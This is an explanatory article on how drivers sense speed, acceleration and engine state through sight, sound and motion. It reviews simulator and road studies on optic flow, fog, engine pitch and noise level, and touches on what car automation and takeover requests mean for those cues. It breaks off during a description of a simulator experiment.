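# How drivers sense speed, engine state and acceleration, and what automation does to those cues

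## What drivers need to know about their car, and how it reaches them

Drivers keep track of what their car is doing mainly through their senses. They see the road move past, hear the engine, the tyres and the wind, and feel acceleration in the inner ear, against the seat and through the steering wheel and pedals. Vehicle state is the car's speed, acceleration, direction and grip, and the load and condition of its engine or motor, at a given moment. A cue is anything a driver can see, hear or feel that carries information about that state. Walker, Stanton and Salmon (2018), in *Vehicle Feedback and Driver Situation Awareness*, describe a trend in car design towards isolating the driver from such cues, usually for comfort and increasingly because of automation. They say the evidence on how this affects drivers is still largely anecdotal, such as older drivers' memories of first cars in which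 "doing 70mph really felt like it".

A driver joining a motorway in a petrol car with a manual gearbox uses most of the cues at once. The car leaves a roundabout at about 25 mph in second gear. By the end of the slip road, perhaps fifteen seconds later, it should have nearly matched the speed of the motorway traffic. In that time the driver changes gear two or three times, picks a gap and steers into it.

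| What the driver must know | Why it matters on the slip road | Where the information comes from | Instrument that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | To match the traffic in the near lane | The scene streaming past (optic flow); engine, tyre and wind noise | Speedometer |
| Rate of gain | To judge whether the car will be fast enough before the slip road ends | Pressure of the seat on the back; the inner ear; the rising engine note | None |
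| Engine load | To know whether more pedal will bring more speed | Sound and vibration of the engine; the car's response to the accelerator | None in most cars |
| Gear | To change up in time, and to avoid the wrong gear when power is needed | The lever under the hand; the engine note set against road speed | Rev counter, indirectly; a gear display in some cars |
| Grip | To know how hard the tyres can push and turn on a wet bend | Torque in the steering wheel; sideways force on the body; tyre noise | None, apart from a warning light once traction control is already working |

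The dashboard shows speed exactly and engine speed roughly, but drivers have to sense most of what they need to know from the car itself.

### Driving as a feedback loop

Drivers use these cues in a loop in which they act, perceive the result and correct. Nash, Cole and Bigler (2016), in *A review of human sensory dynamics*, describe this in engineering terms as a combination of feedforward and feedback control. In feedforward control, the driver looks at the road ahead and chooses a steering angle and pedal position in advance, based on a learned sense of how the car responds. In feedback control, the driver senses how the car is moving, compares that with what was intended, and corrects the difference, which may come from a gust of wind, a rough surface or the driver's own imprecise movements.

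On a slip road, a driver presses the accelerator the usual amount and expects the usual acceleration. If the car is full of passengers or the road climbs, the push in the back is weaker than expected and the engine note rises more slowly, so the driver presses harder or stays in third gear a little longer. The driver makes this correction without using the instruments and may not notice making it.

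Loops of this kind work better with shorter delays, and the delay depends on the cue. Nash and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers responded to simulated wind gusts. Drivers took an average of 0.56 seconds to react with the picture alone and 0.44 seconds when the simulator also moved. A car at 70 mph travels nearly four metres in the time saved. Both figures include everything from the gust to the movement of the hands, so they give little information about the speed of any one sense, but they do show that physical motion helped drivers who could already see the road.

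The driver has just pressed the pedal and expects a particular result, which makes the sensation that follows easier to interpret. A passenger receives many of the same cues but has no such expectation to compare them with.

Drivers hear the engine and feel the pressure of the seat continuously, without trying to, but they have to look away from the road to read the speedometer. Birrell and Fowkes (2014), in *Glance behaviours when using an in-vehicle smart driving aid*, filmed 15 people driving a manual diesel Ford Focus on English motorways, town streets and country roads, and coded where they looked over about 23 minutes. When driving without the aid, they spent 78% of the time looking at the centre of the road. They spent 3.6% looking at the instrument panel, gear lever, handbrake and other driving controls combined, in glances averaging 0.62 seconds. That is between three and four glances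 a minute, so they must have looked at the speedometer less often than that.

Prpic, Gherri and Lugli (2024), in *A perspective review on the role of engine sound in speed perception*, report that drivers seldom check the speedometer and overestimate how often they do, though the studies they cite for this date from 1969 and 1972. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy* followed a single expert on real roads, who checked the speedometer, rev counter and mirrors regularly, mostly on straights, where steering requires less visual attention.

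Drivers may also rely more on the speedometer when motion cues are missing. In *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance*, 23 people drove a simulator at three levels of motion. Of the time they spent looking at either the road or the dashboard, the share spent on the road rose from 81.9% with no motion to 85.4% with full motion. This small shift is what one would expect if people who cannot feel the car slow down check the speedometer instead.

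### The "90% visual" claim

The claim that 90% of the information drivers use is visual appears often in the driving literature. Sivak (1996), in *The Information That Drivers Use*, looked for evidence and found neither data to support such a figure nor a system of measurement in which it would be meaningful. Sivak still thought it likely that the information is predominantly visual, and objected only to the precise percentage. Similar percentages have appeared since then. *Driver's Visual Attention Characteristics and Their Emotional Influencing Mechanism* puts the visual share of traffic information at more than 80%.

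The percentage of a driver's information that comes from vision is hard to define because nobody has said what the total would consist of. If the total were all the raw data reaching the nervous system, most of the visual part would be hedges, clouds and the backs of other cars, which the driver does not use. If it were only useful information, some of it would arrive through more than one sense. The flow of the road and the pitch of the engine both indicate that the car is gaining speed, and there is no obvious way to divide that information between vision and hearing. Removing one sense at a time does not help much either. A driver with closed eyes soon leaves the road, which shows that vision is necessary but not how large its share is.

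Merat and Jamson report in *A Driving Simulator Study to Examine the Role of Vehicle Acoustics* that Sivak, for his own paper, searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, for articles on driving and the senses. Vision was the subject of 84% of them, and sound, touch, the sense of movement, smell and taste shared the other 16%. This count measures what researchers chose to study, so it doesn't support the old claim. Vision could dominate the journals whatever drivers do in their cars, because it is easy to present on a screen and licensing authorities test eyesight.

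Nash and colleagues point out that vision is the only sense that shows the driver the shape of the road ahead. Drivers also can't steer into a gap in traffic without it. But they sense the car's own motion in several ways. The review *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* calls vision the primary input, but it also describes the perception of self-motion as combining optic flow with signals from the inner ear and the body.

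### Situation awareness, automation levels and the takeover request

Knowing the state of the car is part of what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's account, the most widely used, has three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* sets out as perception, comprehension and projection. On the slip road, perception means noticing the lorry in the near lane, the sound of the engine and the wet surface. Comprehension means understanding from these that the lorry is faster than the car and that the car is in too high a gear to catch up quickly. Projection means predicting that the lorry will block the end of the slip road in five seconds unless the driver changes down or falls in behind it. Each level depends on those below, so a driver who misjudges the car's acceleration will also misjudge the gap.

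It is less clear how much awareness routine car handling requires. *The Effect of Driver Cognitive Abilities and Distractions in Situation Awareness* (2016) discusses two earlier models, by Matthews and colleagues and by Ward, in which steering and speed control need little situation awareness at any level because practised drivers do them automatically. Neither model included quantitative data. If the models are right, a driver could lose much of the feel of the car and still understand the traffic well. But handling may be automatic because drivers have so many cues, in which case it could start to demand attention when there are fewer.

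Automation has numbered levels too, unrelated to Endsley's. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and two of its steps matter most here:

- **Partial automation (Level 2):** the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. Once on the motorway, the driver can let the car hold its lane and its distance, but must keep watching and must step in unprompted if it drifts towards the lorry.
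- **Conditional automation (Level 3):** the car drives itself under set conditions, for instance in slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away and read messages. The driver must take over when asked.

A takeover request is a signal from the car that the driver should resume control. It might be a chime and a flashing message as the car nears roadworks where the lane markings end. The driver then needs much of the information in the table above within seconds, after a period of neither steering nor braking (which researchers call being out of the loop). At Level 2 there may be no request, because the system can fail without detecting that anything is wrong.

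### How researchers measure what drivers perceive

Asking people how fast they are going tests both their sense of speed and their ability to put a number on it. A forced-choice test removes the need for a number. A participant watches two clips filmed from the driver's seat, one at 100 km/h and the other slightly faster or slower, and says which is faster. "The same" is not an option, so someone who perceives no difference will be right half the time by luck. As the difference grows, the share of correct answers rises smoothly towards 100%. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the speed difference at which that share reaches a set value, often 75%.

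The larger a quantity is, the more it usually has to change before anyone notices. Ernst Weber found with lifted weights that the just noticeable difference (JND) grew in proportion to the weight, and many other senses roughly follow the same rule. If *I* is the quantity and Δ*I* the JND, the Weber fraction is Δ*I*/*I*. The proportion breaks down near zero, because a stimulus must reach some minimum size to be detected at all. Nash and colleagues therefore describe the JND as a straight line that starts from this minimum and rises with a slope equal to the Weber fraction.

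Li, Parizet and Colangeli (2026), in *The Influence of Interior Noise on Just-Noticeable Speed Differences*, gave 30 people a forced-choice test with pairs of motorway clips. At 100 km/h, the mean just-noticeable difference in speed was 1.93 km/h with combustion-car sound, 3.48 km/h with electric-car sound and 5.15 km/h in silence. Without sound, people would therefore often miss a drift from 100 to 102 km/h.

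Measured thresholds depend heavily on the method. *Characterizing Human Perception of Speed Differences in Walking* tested healthy young adults on a treadmill whose two belts ran at different speeds. The threshold was 4.7% of the mean belt speed when measured by forced choice. An earlier study of a similar group raised the difference step by step until people said they felt it, and found a threshold of 13%. People answering yes or no decide how sure to be before saying yes, so a cautious person will appear less sensitive. Comparing thresholds from the two kinds of test can therefore mislead.

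A driver's sense of speed can go wrong in two separate ways. Bias is a consistent error, as when a driver judges 80 mph to be 70 but may still notice at once when the car gains 2 mph. Poor resolution is a failure to notice changes, such as the speed wandering by 5 mph either way, even though the driver's estimates may be right on average. Forced-choice tests reveal both, using the just-noticeable difference (JND) to measure resolution and the point of subjective equality, the speed at which one stimulus seems as fast as another, to measure bias. *Not proportional after all*, a study of moving objects on a screen, took both measures from each participant's answers and found that accompanying beeps shifted the point of subjective equality at slow, medium and fast speeds.

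Driving tests separate bias from resolution less cleanly. Merat and Jamson had 12 drivers try to hold 30 and 70 mph in a simulator with the speedometer switched off. The average departure from the target indicates bias. The variation around each driver's own average partly reflects resolution, but also how steadily the driver held the pedal and how much the task mattered to them. Prpic and colleagues prefer forced choices with film clips for this reason, and note that the results of this method vary much less from person to person.

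The drawback is that participants sit and watch rather than drive. Prpic and colleagues defend this with a road study in which drivers' and passengers' errors in judging speed were highly correlated. That supports the method less than it seems to, because two sets of errors can be highly correlated even when one is twice as large as the other. Nash and colleagues report that motion thresholds during active control are around 1.6 times those of people who only sit and attend, and that mental load also raises them. Laboratory thresholds are therefore best read as the smallest differences a driver could detect under ideal conditions.

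### What simulators can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on drivers comes from simulators, because they let researchers remove one cue at a time and repeat the same hazard for everyone without the danger of a real crash. A fixed-base simulator can reproduce the view and sound of driving, but it stays still, so the driver's inner ear can't sense the car's acceleration. A moving-base simulator shifts and tilts the driver to imitate acceleration.

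Whether a simulator moves can reverse a result. In one experiment that Prpic and colleagues describe, people in a fixed-base simulator failed to change lanes properly once they could no longer see the road. In a follow-up study, drivers steered accurately without visual feedback when the simulator moved. The fixed-base result alone would suggest that drivers cannot steer a lane change by feel.

Moving-base simulators are also limited, because none has room for the many seconds of forward acceleration that the slip road requires. Designers instead tilt the cabin slowly backwards while the screen shows the car speeding up. The driver feels pushed into the seat because the organs that sense linear acceleration cannot distinguish it from a tilt relative to gravity. The picture helps to hide the rotation. Nash and colleagues cite experiments in which a visual scene of acceleration raised the threshold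 for noticing rotation five- or sixfold. The sustained push is still weaker than in a car driven hard, and a sudden push is difficult to reproduce by tilting.

Simulators do not reproduce danger, and people take risks in them that they might not take on a road. Simulator results do not always match those from real driving. Prpic and colleagues cite a validation study that found similar speed perception in both settings. They also cite a simulator study in which people underestimated speed more by day than by night, whereas a road study found that changes in lighting had little effect on speed estimates. In a fixed-base simulator, which does not move, even someone driving manually does not feel the forces of acceleration and braking, so comparing manual with automated driving there cannot show what drivers gain from feeling them.

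## Seeing speed

A fixed-base simulator still gives people a strong sense of speed, because the moving picture alone provides much of the information. As a car moves forward, the point it is heading for stays still in the driver's view. The rest of the scene spreads outwards from that point, slowly near it and quickly towards the edges. The American psychologist James Gibson described this pattern, called optic flow, in the 1950s and argued that people and animals use it to guide their movement. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship between speed perception and eye movement*, credit Gibson with proposing that people also use it to judge speed.

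### How fast the road moves across the eye

The geometry is simplest for one point on the road straight ahead, such as a patch of fresh tar. Suppose the driver's eye is at height *h* and the patch is a distance *d* in front. The patch lies at an angle θ below the horizon, where tan θ = *h*/*d*. As the car approaches at speed *v*, *d* shrinks and the patch slides down the driver's view. Differentiating θ = arctan(*h*/*d*) with respect to time gives the speed of the slide:

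angular speed = *v*·*h* / (*h*² + *d*²)

The answer is in radians per second, and multiplying by 57.3 turns it into degrees. For a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) and an eye 1.2 m above the road, the formula gives these values:

| Distance ahead | Angle below the horizon | Angular speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.1° | 0.6° per second |
| 30 m | 2.3° | 2.3° per second |
| 16 m | 4.3° | 8° per second |
| 6 m | 11.3° | 55° per second |
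| 3 m | 21.8° | 198° per second |

Distance slows the flow in two ways. The car is driving almost straight at a distant patch, so very little of the motion is across the line of sight, and that sideways motion covers a smaller angle because the patch is far away.

The bonnet of most cars hides the road 3 m ahead of the driver's eye, but the driver can see road and verge about 3 m to the side. The formula also works there if *h* is the object's distance from the straight line along which the eye travels. A marker post at eye level, 3 m to the side of that line, moves at about 19° per second when it is 16 m ahead and at more than 570° per second as it passes the window.

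Drivers mostly look at the slow part of this pattern. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) report in *Getting back into the loop* that drivers usually fix their eyes on a point one to two seconds ahead, which is 30 to 60 m at 30 m/s. If the car gains 1 m/s, a patch of road 60 m away speeds up by only 0.02° per second, while one 3 m away speeds up by more than 6° per second. Both changes are the same fraction of the original motion, but very slow motion is hard to detect. Drivers therefore get most of their visual information about speed from the near road and the edges of their view, largely without looking there.

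### Why the same speed looks slower from a higher seat

Optic flow gives speed relative to eye height, not in metres per second. If a patch of road is *n* eye heights away, so that *d* = *n*·*h*, the formula becomes (*v*/*h*) / (1 + *n*²), and speed appears in it only as *v*/*h*, the number of eye heights the car covers each second. At 30 m/s, a car driver with an eye height of 1.2 m covers 25 eye heights per second. A van driver with an eye height of 1.8 m covers about 17 at that speed, the same as the car driver at 20 m/s. Someone who switched from the car to the van and kept judging speed from the road surface in the same way would mistake 67 mph for about 45 mph.

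The comparison is between points at the same angle below the horizon. At 10° below, the road moves at about 43° per second for the car driver and 29° per second for the van driver. A patch of road 16 m away moves faster for the van driver, at about 12° per second against 8°, but it also sits lower in the van driver's view, where the driver would expect faster motion.

In *The need for speed*, Kountouriotis, Mole and colleagues (2016) expect the reverse effect as well, that a low seat on a narrow country lane makes speed seem higher, but they did not test this. For tall vehicles, the geometry predicts an error only in drivers who have not adjusted to the new height. Regular van drivers have had many chances to compare how the road looks with the speedometer. Objects of familiar size, such as other cars, also give a sense of scale that a bare road surface lacks.

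### Time to contact

A driver approaching a queue of traffic needs to know how much time is left before reaching it, and can judge this by sight without knowing the speed or the distance. As the car gets closer, the image of the last vehicle in the queue grows. Dividing the angle the image fills by the rate at which that angle is growing gives the time to contact, which the psychologist David Lee called tau in his 1976 analysis. Mole and colleagues (2019) list this optic expansion among the cues available to drivers.

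A vehicle of width *W* at distance *Z* fills an angle of roughly *W*/*Z* radians in the driver's view. At a closing speed *V*, the angle grows at about *W*·*V*/*Z*² radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels the width and leaves *Z*/*V*, the time to contact if the closing speed stays the same. A car 1.8 m wide and 60 m away fills about 1.7°. If the driver is closing on it at 15 m/s, the angle grows by about 0.43° per second, and dividing 1.7 by 0.43 gives a time to contact of about four seconds. A lorry of any width at the same distance and closing speed would give the same result, because a wider image grows proportionally faster.

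Tau can also show whether the driver is braking hard enough. It falls by one second every second without braking, and by half a second every second under steady braking that would stop the car exactly at the bumper in front. If tau falls faster than that, the car will hit the queue unless the driver brakes harder. If it falls more slowly, the car will stop short. In principle, a driver can therefore stop safely by braking hard enough that tau falls by no more than half a second every second.

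Drivers have to learn how far to move the pedal, because the rule does not specify this and it depends on the car. Mole and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which people given a stronger brake adjusted to it within about ten trials, even though they saw the result for only one second on each trial. Tau is also less useful at long range. When the stationary car is 150 m away, its image grows by only about 0.07° per second, so drivers may see the queue well before noticing how quickly they are approaching it.

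### Narrow views

If drivers judge speed mostly from the edges of their view, hiding those edges should make a car seem slower. In *Influence of the size of the field of view on motion perception* (2009), Pretto, Ogier and colleagues tested ten people in front of a screen that wrapped 230° around them. In each trial, viewers saw two bursts of white dots streaming towards them for 0.7 seconds and said which was faster. One burst always filled the screen and simulated travel at 5 m/s. The other appeared only inside or only outside a central disc, and a computer varied its speed to find the speed at which the two seemed equally fast.

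Dots inside discs narrower than 60° looked too slow, and smaller discs made them look slower still. With the centre masked, the dots looked too fast, even when the mask covered only the central 10°. The just-noticeable difference did not change reliably, so the masks biased people's sense of speed without making it less precise. Pretto and colleagues attribute the bias to the slow motion near the centre. If people take something like an average of the flow they can see, showing only the centre lowers the average and masking the centre raises it.

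The simulated speed was only 11 mph, and there was no road. Solari, Caramenti and colleagues (2019), three of whom had worked on the 2009 experiment, repeated the test in *A Biologically-Inspired Model to Predict Perceived Visual Speed* and only partly confirmed the result. Motion confined to the central 10° again looked slowest, but with plain dots the difference from the full screen was not statistically significant. Masking the centre made motion look significantly faster only when the dots were replaced by spheres that grew as they approached. With eight people and thirteen viewing conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than the 60° limit.

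Film of real roads gave a different result. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective*, showed 30 people 192 five-second clips recorded at 5 to 65 mph and asked them to estimate the speed. When the picture filled 88° of the view, as it would from the car, people guessed 4.6 mph too low on average. When it was 38% of that width, the error was only 0.8 mph. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because people are more used to watching small moving pictures than life-size ones. The result does not directly contradict the dot experiments, because shrinking a picture keeps the roadside in view, whereas a mask removes it.

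People in the same study overestimated low speeds and underestimated high ones, and were most accurate at 25–35 mph. Some of this may come from a habit of avoiding extreme answers, which would pull guesses towards the middle of the range. That habit doesn't so easily explain why the 13 people who had never driven underestimated by 6.4 mph on wide, open roads but by only 4.6 mph on narrow ones, where buildings and other vehicles are close and flow past faster. Road width made no difference to experienced drivers, some of whom said they had watched the dashed lane markings to avoid being misled by the slow scenery.

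### Fog

Fog doubles the risk of a crash, according to *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* (Culham, 2012). Culham describes a widely accepted explanation, that drivers in fog underestimate their speed and go faster to compensate. The experiments behind this idea reduced contrast evenly across the whole picture, as a dirty windscreen does. *Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) points out that real fog hides distant things much more than near ones. Pretto and colleagues compared the two kinds of poor visibility, keeping the overall loss of contrast the same.

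Twelve experienced drivers judged which of two simulated road scenes was moving faster, and ten others then drove at set speeds without a speedometer. The speeds in both tests were 40, 60 and 90 km/h, which average 63. In the middle column below, a lower number means the scene looked faster, because it seemed to match a clear scene's speed while moving more slowly.

| Visibility | Speed that matched a clear scene | Speed people drove |
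|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 55 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Severe fog | 42 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Moderate even haze | 96 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Severe even haze | 95 km/h | 101 km/h |

Realistic fog made the road seem to move faster, and people drove more slowly. Uniform haze made it seem to move more slowly, and they drove faster. Drivers went well above their target speeds even with a clear view, so the differences between rows are more informative than the speeds themselves.

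Pretto and colleagues then invented an "anti-fog", which hid the near road and left the distance clear. Ten more people, asked to drive at 60 km/h, averaged 53 km/h in ordinary fog, 68 km/h in clear conditions and 104 km/h in anti-fog. These results fit the experiments with masks, since ordinary fog covers the centre of the view, where the image moves slowly, and leaves the faster-moving edges visible.

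Later work largely accepts the distinction. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* summarizes the evidence as showing that people overestimate speed in fog and underestimate it when contrast falls evenly. Kountouriotis and colleagues, however, list fog among the conditions that lower perceived speed, citing the 2012 experiments, although the realistic fog in those experiments raised it. It is less clear whether uniform haze also makes speeds harder to tell apart. *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* describes one simulator study that found this effect and a more sophisticated one that did not.

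Foggy roads could still be dangerous even if drivers overestimate their speed. Drivers in the simulator slowed by 14 km/h in severe fog, which may not be enough for them to stop within the distance they could see. People also overestimate distances in fog, so they may follow the car in front too closely. The simulated road was bordered by plain grass and had no trees, posts or tail lights, any of which might change what drivers do.

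### Adaptation, road markings and moving lights

How fast drivers think they are going also depends on how fast they have recently been going. After a long time at a steady high speed, a lower speed seems slower than it is, so someone leaving a motorway without checking the speedometer may reach the first bend too fast. In *Investigating the influence of visuospatial stimuli on driver's speed perception*, Köhler, Klatt and colleagues (2023) credit Denton with this finding, known as speed adaptation. Wu and colleagues (2020) add that adaptation lowers perceived speed but improves people's ability to tell speeds apart. A driver on the exit road might therefore notice small drops in speed and still be going much faster than intended.

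Adaptation can also work in the other direction. Mole and colleagues (2019) cite a study of people who had been running on a treadmill, where the legs move but the surroundings do not. When they stepped off, they felt they were moving too fast and walked more slowly.

Road engineers try to counter misjudged speed by painting bars across the lane at shrinking intervals. At 30 m/s, a driver passes five bars per second if they are 6 m apart. When the gap shrinks to 3 m, the driver must slow to 15 m/s to keep passing five per second, and one who doesn't will feel that the car is speeding up. Köhler and colleagues cite a study in which such bars cut average speed by up to 4 mph.

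Köhler and colleagues tested red roadside lights that appeared to run towards the driver, adding to the flow. People compared silent three-second clips of a road with lights against a clip of the same road without them at 100 km/h. In the first experiment, with 28 people, the road had lane markings and posts every 50 m. A clip with lights had to run at about 97 km/h to seem as fast as the plain road, whether the lights moved or stayed still. Most people had been counting posts or gaps in the markings. The second experiment removed both, and moving lights then made the road seem considerably faster. Among the 28 people analysed, the matching speed was 80.3 km/h with moving lights and 93.8 km/h with still ones.

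The design of the second experiment may have exaggerated this difference. Clips with moving lights ran at 60 to 100 km/h and those with still lights at 80 to 120. Unsure participants who said "faster" about half the time would produce a match near the middle of each range, at 80 and 100 km/h, and the results were not far from that. Köhler and colleagues argue that the range should not matter. It did not seem to matter in the first experiment, where the ranges also differed, but participants there could use posts and markings to judge speed. In an earlier field test by the same group, drivers slowed for still and moving lights alike, perhaps because they took any red light as a warning.

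### How the speed of the flow changes steering

Flow speed affects where drivers steer, even when painted edges show them where the road goes. Kountouriotis and colleagues asked 19 people to keep to the middle of a simulated path, 3 m wide, through a steady bend. They always travelled at 13.8 m/s (31 mph), but the experimenters rotated the textured ground on either side to make the flow faster or slower than normal for that speed. People drifted towards the outside of the bend when the flow was less than half its normal speed, and towards the inside when it was double.

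The direction of the drift did not depend on which side of the path moved faster. Bees even out the flow on their two sides, but people seem to average it across the whole scene. Most models of steering leave out flow speed because it does not by itself indicate which way to turn.

Mole, Kountouriotis and colleagues (2016), in *Optic Flow Speed Modulates Guidance Level Control*, tested which part of steering flow speed affects. Thirteen drivers rounded bends at a true 30 mph while the ground flowed past as if at 20, 30 or 40 mph. Fast flow generally made them oversteer, towards the inside edge, and slow flow made them understeer, towards the outside. The bias was large when they could see the whole road or only the part beyond 12 m, and much smaller when they could see only the nearest 6 m. Drivers use the far road to prepare for what is coming and the near road to correct their position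 in the lane, so flow speed seems to affect mainly the preparation.

The bias appeared both when drivers looked where they liked and when they kept their eyes on a cross 16 m ahead, so a change in where they looked does not explain it.

A likely reason is that a faster car has to turn more quickly to follow the same bend. On a bend with a radius of 60 m, a car must turn at 12.8° per second at 30 mph and about 17° per second at 40 mph. A driver who took the 40 mph flow as the true speed would turn too sharply. The simulator may have made this mistake easier to make, because the angle of its steering wheel directly set how quickly the view turned. In a real car at moderate speeds, a given wheel angle produces roughly the same curve whatever the speed, so the same misjudgement might not take the car as far off line.

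There is also some evidence from freer driving. In *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, eight people steered around an S-shaped track in virtual reality. Their steering corrections correlated with the flow reaching their eyes, though this doesn't show that the flow caused the corrections. Kountouriotis and colleagues suggest that ordinary changes in flow, such as those between a dark road and a narrow lane lined with hedges, could cause steering errors even where the lane markings are clear.

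## Hearing the engine, the tyres and the wind

Drivers can hear how fast the engine is turning and how hard it is working, which they cannot tell from the view ahead. They also hear tyre and wind noise, which grows louder as the car speeds up. Electric cars have tyre and wind noise but no combustion engine, so comparing them with combustion-engine cars helps to show what engine sound contributes.

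### Engine pitch and road speed

Nearly all petrol and diesel cars have four-stroke engines. Each cylinder draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and pushes out the exhaust, which together take two turns of the crankshaft. A cylinder therefore fires once every two revolutions, and the whole engine fires at this rate:

firing frequency = revolutions per second × number of cylinders ÷ 2

At 3,000 rpm the crankshaft turns 50 times a second, so a four-cylinder engine fires 100 times a second. The driver hears a hum at 100 Hz, close to the note on the bottom line of the bass clef, along with higher tones. At the same engine speed, a three-cylinder engine hums at 75 Hz and a six-cylinder engine at 150 Hz.

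In any one gear, engine speed and the pitch of the engine's sound are proportional to road speed. A 5% increase in road speed raises the pitch by 5%, slightly less than a semitone. Changing gear changes the ratio of pitch to road speed. The table gives the firing frequency of a four-cylinder car whose second, third, fourth and fifth gears cover 10, 15, 20 and 25 mph for every 1,000 rpm.

| Gear | 30 mph | 45 mph | 60 mph |
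|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 Hz | 150 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Third | 67 Hz | 100 Hz | 133 Hz |
| Fourth | 50 Hz | 75 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Fifth | 40 Hz | 60 Hz | 80 Hz |

An engine can hum at 100 Hz at 30, 45 or 60 mph, depending on the gear. A driver who changes from second to third at 45 mph hears the hum's frequency fall by a third, although the car has hardly slowed. *Influence du retour sonore dans l'habitacle automobile sur la perception de mouvement*, by Denjean, Roussarie and colleagues, describes engine pitch as closely tied to speed only between gear changes. A continuously variable transmission, an automatic gearbox with no fixed gears, weakens the link further because it can hold the engine at one speed while the car accelerates.

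### Load, gear choice and faults

Pressing the accelerator makes each combustion stronger, so the engine gets louder and harsher before its pitch rises. Drivers can therefore hear load separately from engine speed. If the engine gets louder on a hill while its pitch stays level or falls, the engine is working harder without making the car go faster.

People also associate this growth in sound with power. *Creating the Illusion of Sportiness* (Melman, Visser and colleagues, 2021) cites a test-track study in which acoustics experts rated cars as sportier the more their sound grew under acceleration. The cars whose sound grew more were also more powerful, but a follow-up with artificial sound found that sound and torque each contributed to the impression of sportiness.

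Pitch and load together help a driver choose a gear. At 30 mph in fifth, the engine in the table turns at only 1,200 rpm and has little power in reserve, so pressing the pedal produces a deep drone and not much acceleration. At 60 mph in second, it turns at 6,000 rpm, close to the limit of many engines. With practice, drivers can change gear by ear without looking at the rev counter.

Some faults change the engine's sound by changing how often its cylinders fire. In a misfire, a cylinder fails to burn its fuel. If one cylinder of four stops working at 3,000 rpm, the engine fires 75 times a second instead of 100, and the gap left by the dead cylinder recurs 25 times a second, adding a low rumble. At an idle of 900 rpm, the gap recurs only 7.5 times a second, slowly enough for the driver to hear and feel a rapid stumble.

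Knock is a fault of petrol engines in which part of the fuel mixture ignites by itself before the flame from the spark plug reaches it. The resulting pressure waves bounce across the cylinder and ring at several thousand hertz. The pitch depends mainly on the cylinder's width and hardly at all on engine speed, so knock sounds like a metallic rattle on top of the normal hum. It is most likely under heavy load at low revs, such as when a driver accelerates uphill in too high a gear.

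Drivers can detect other problems by comparing the engine note with the car's movement. If the pitch rises but the car doesn't speed up, the clutch may be slipping. A hum that varies with road speed but not with the gear selected probably comes from the wheels or tyres.

This shows what information the sound contains, but not how often drivers notice it. The simulator experiments that Prpic and colleagues review do not show that either, because they all measured speed. In modern engines, the control unit also detects misfires and turns on a warning light, and many petrol engines adjust the spark when a sensor picks up knock.

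### Tyre and wind noise

Tyre and wind noise are in one respect a simpler guide to speed than engine noise, because they do not depend on the gear. Both are rushing sounds spread over many frequencies, usually without a clear pitch, so drivers judge them mainly by loudness. Denjean and colleagues cite a comparison in which both noises grew louder with speed and had a similar mix of frequencies across several cars. But the relation between loudness and speed can vary greatly between cars, so drivers have to learn it.

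Tyre noise also varies with the texture of the asphalt and whether it is wet or dirty, and wind noise varies with the weather. Prpic and colleagues therefore consider the engine a steadier guide to speed. A car travelling at a constant 60 mph gets louder when it passes from smooth to coarse asphalt, and the driver could mistake this for an increase in speed. Changes in tyre noise also help drivers judge grip, because they can hear standing water or loose gravel under the tyres.

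Small changes in speed barely change loudness. In recordings that Li and colleagues used, the level in an electric car rose from about 46 decibels at 40 km/h to 56 at 100 km/h. If equal percentage gains in speed add equal numbers of decibels, going from 100 to 102 km/h adds only 0.2 decibels, and people usually need a change of around 1 decibel to notice it. The same 2% gain in speed raises the engine's pitch by 2%. For pitches near 150 Hz, Li and colleagues put the smallest noticeable change at 0.5–1.5%. Drivers should therefore notice small changes in speed mainly from engine pitch, while tyre and wind noise give them a rougher idea of how fast the car is going.

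### Driving with less sound

If drivers judge speed partly by loudness, a quieter car should seem slower. Evans (1970) had passengers in a real car estimate its speed, and they underestimated it more when they wore ear protection. Prpic and colleagues note that people in this experiment underestimated speed at 100 km/h. *The influence of auditory feedback on speed choice, violations and comfort* (Hellier, Naweed and colleagues, 2011) describes another road experiment, in which Beers and Hubert asked people to accelerate their own cars to set speeds using only sound as a guide. The drivers fell short of the requested speeds, and by more at higher speeds, so sound seems to have made the cars feel faster than they were.

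Hellier and colleagues also cite a study by Matthews and Cousins in which drivers of small cars estimated speed more accurately than drivers of large ones. Matthews and Cousins attributed this to the small cars' poorer sound insulation. But small cars often have lower seats too, which could make speed seem higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sound.

Horswill and Plooy (2008) tested how noise level affects perceived speed. Seven people compared pairs of clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint and said whether the second was faster or slower than the first. The first always showed 60 km/h with the noise at its real level. The second showed a speed between 48 and 72 km/h, with the noise either at its real level or 5 decibels lower. All seven judged speeds to be slower when the noise was reduced.

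A cut of 5 decibels makes a sound about 30% less loud, so a moderate change in insulation could be enough to affect perceived speed. The sample was tiny, but the result was so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain it. But participants who couldn't tell the clips apart by sight may have chosen the louder one because faster cars are louder. They also heard the quiet and normal sounds within seconds of each other, whereas someone who drives a quiet car every day has no such comparison and can learn how loud that car is at 60 km/h.

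To test whether people drive faster when they hear less, Merat and Jamson asked 12 drivers to hold 30 and 70 mph for two minutes each on an empty three-lane motorway in a moving-base simulator. The first drive had a speedometer and normal sound. The next two had no speedometer, and one of them was also silent. Half the drivers did the silent drive before the one with sound.

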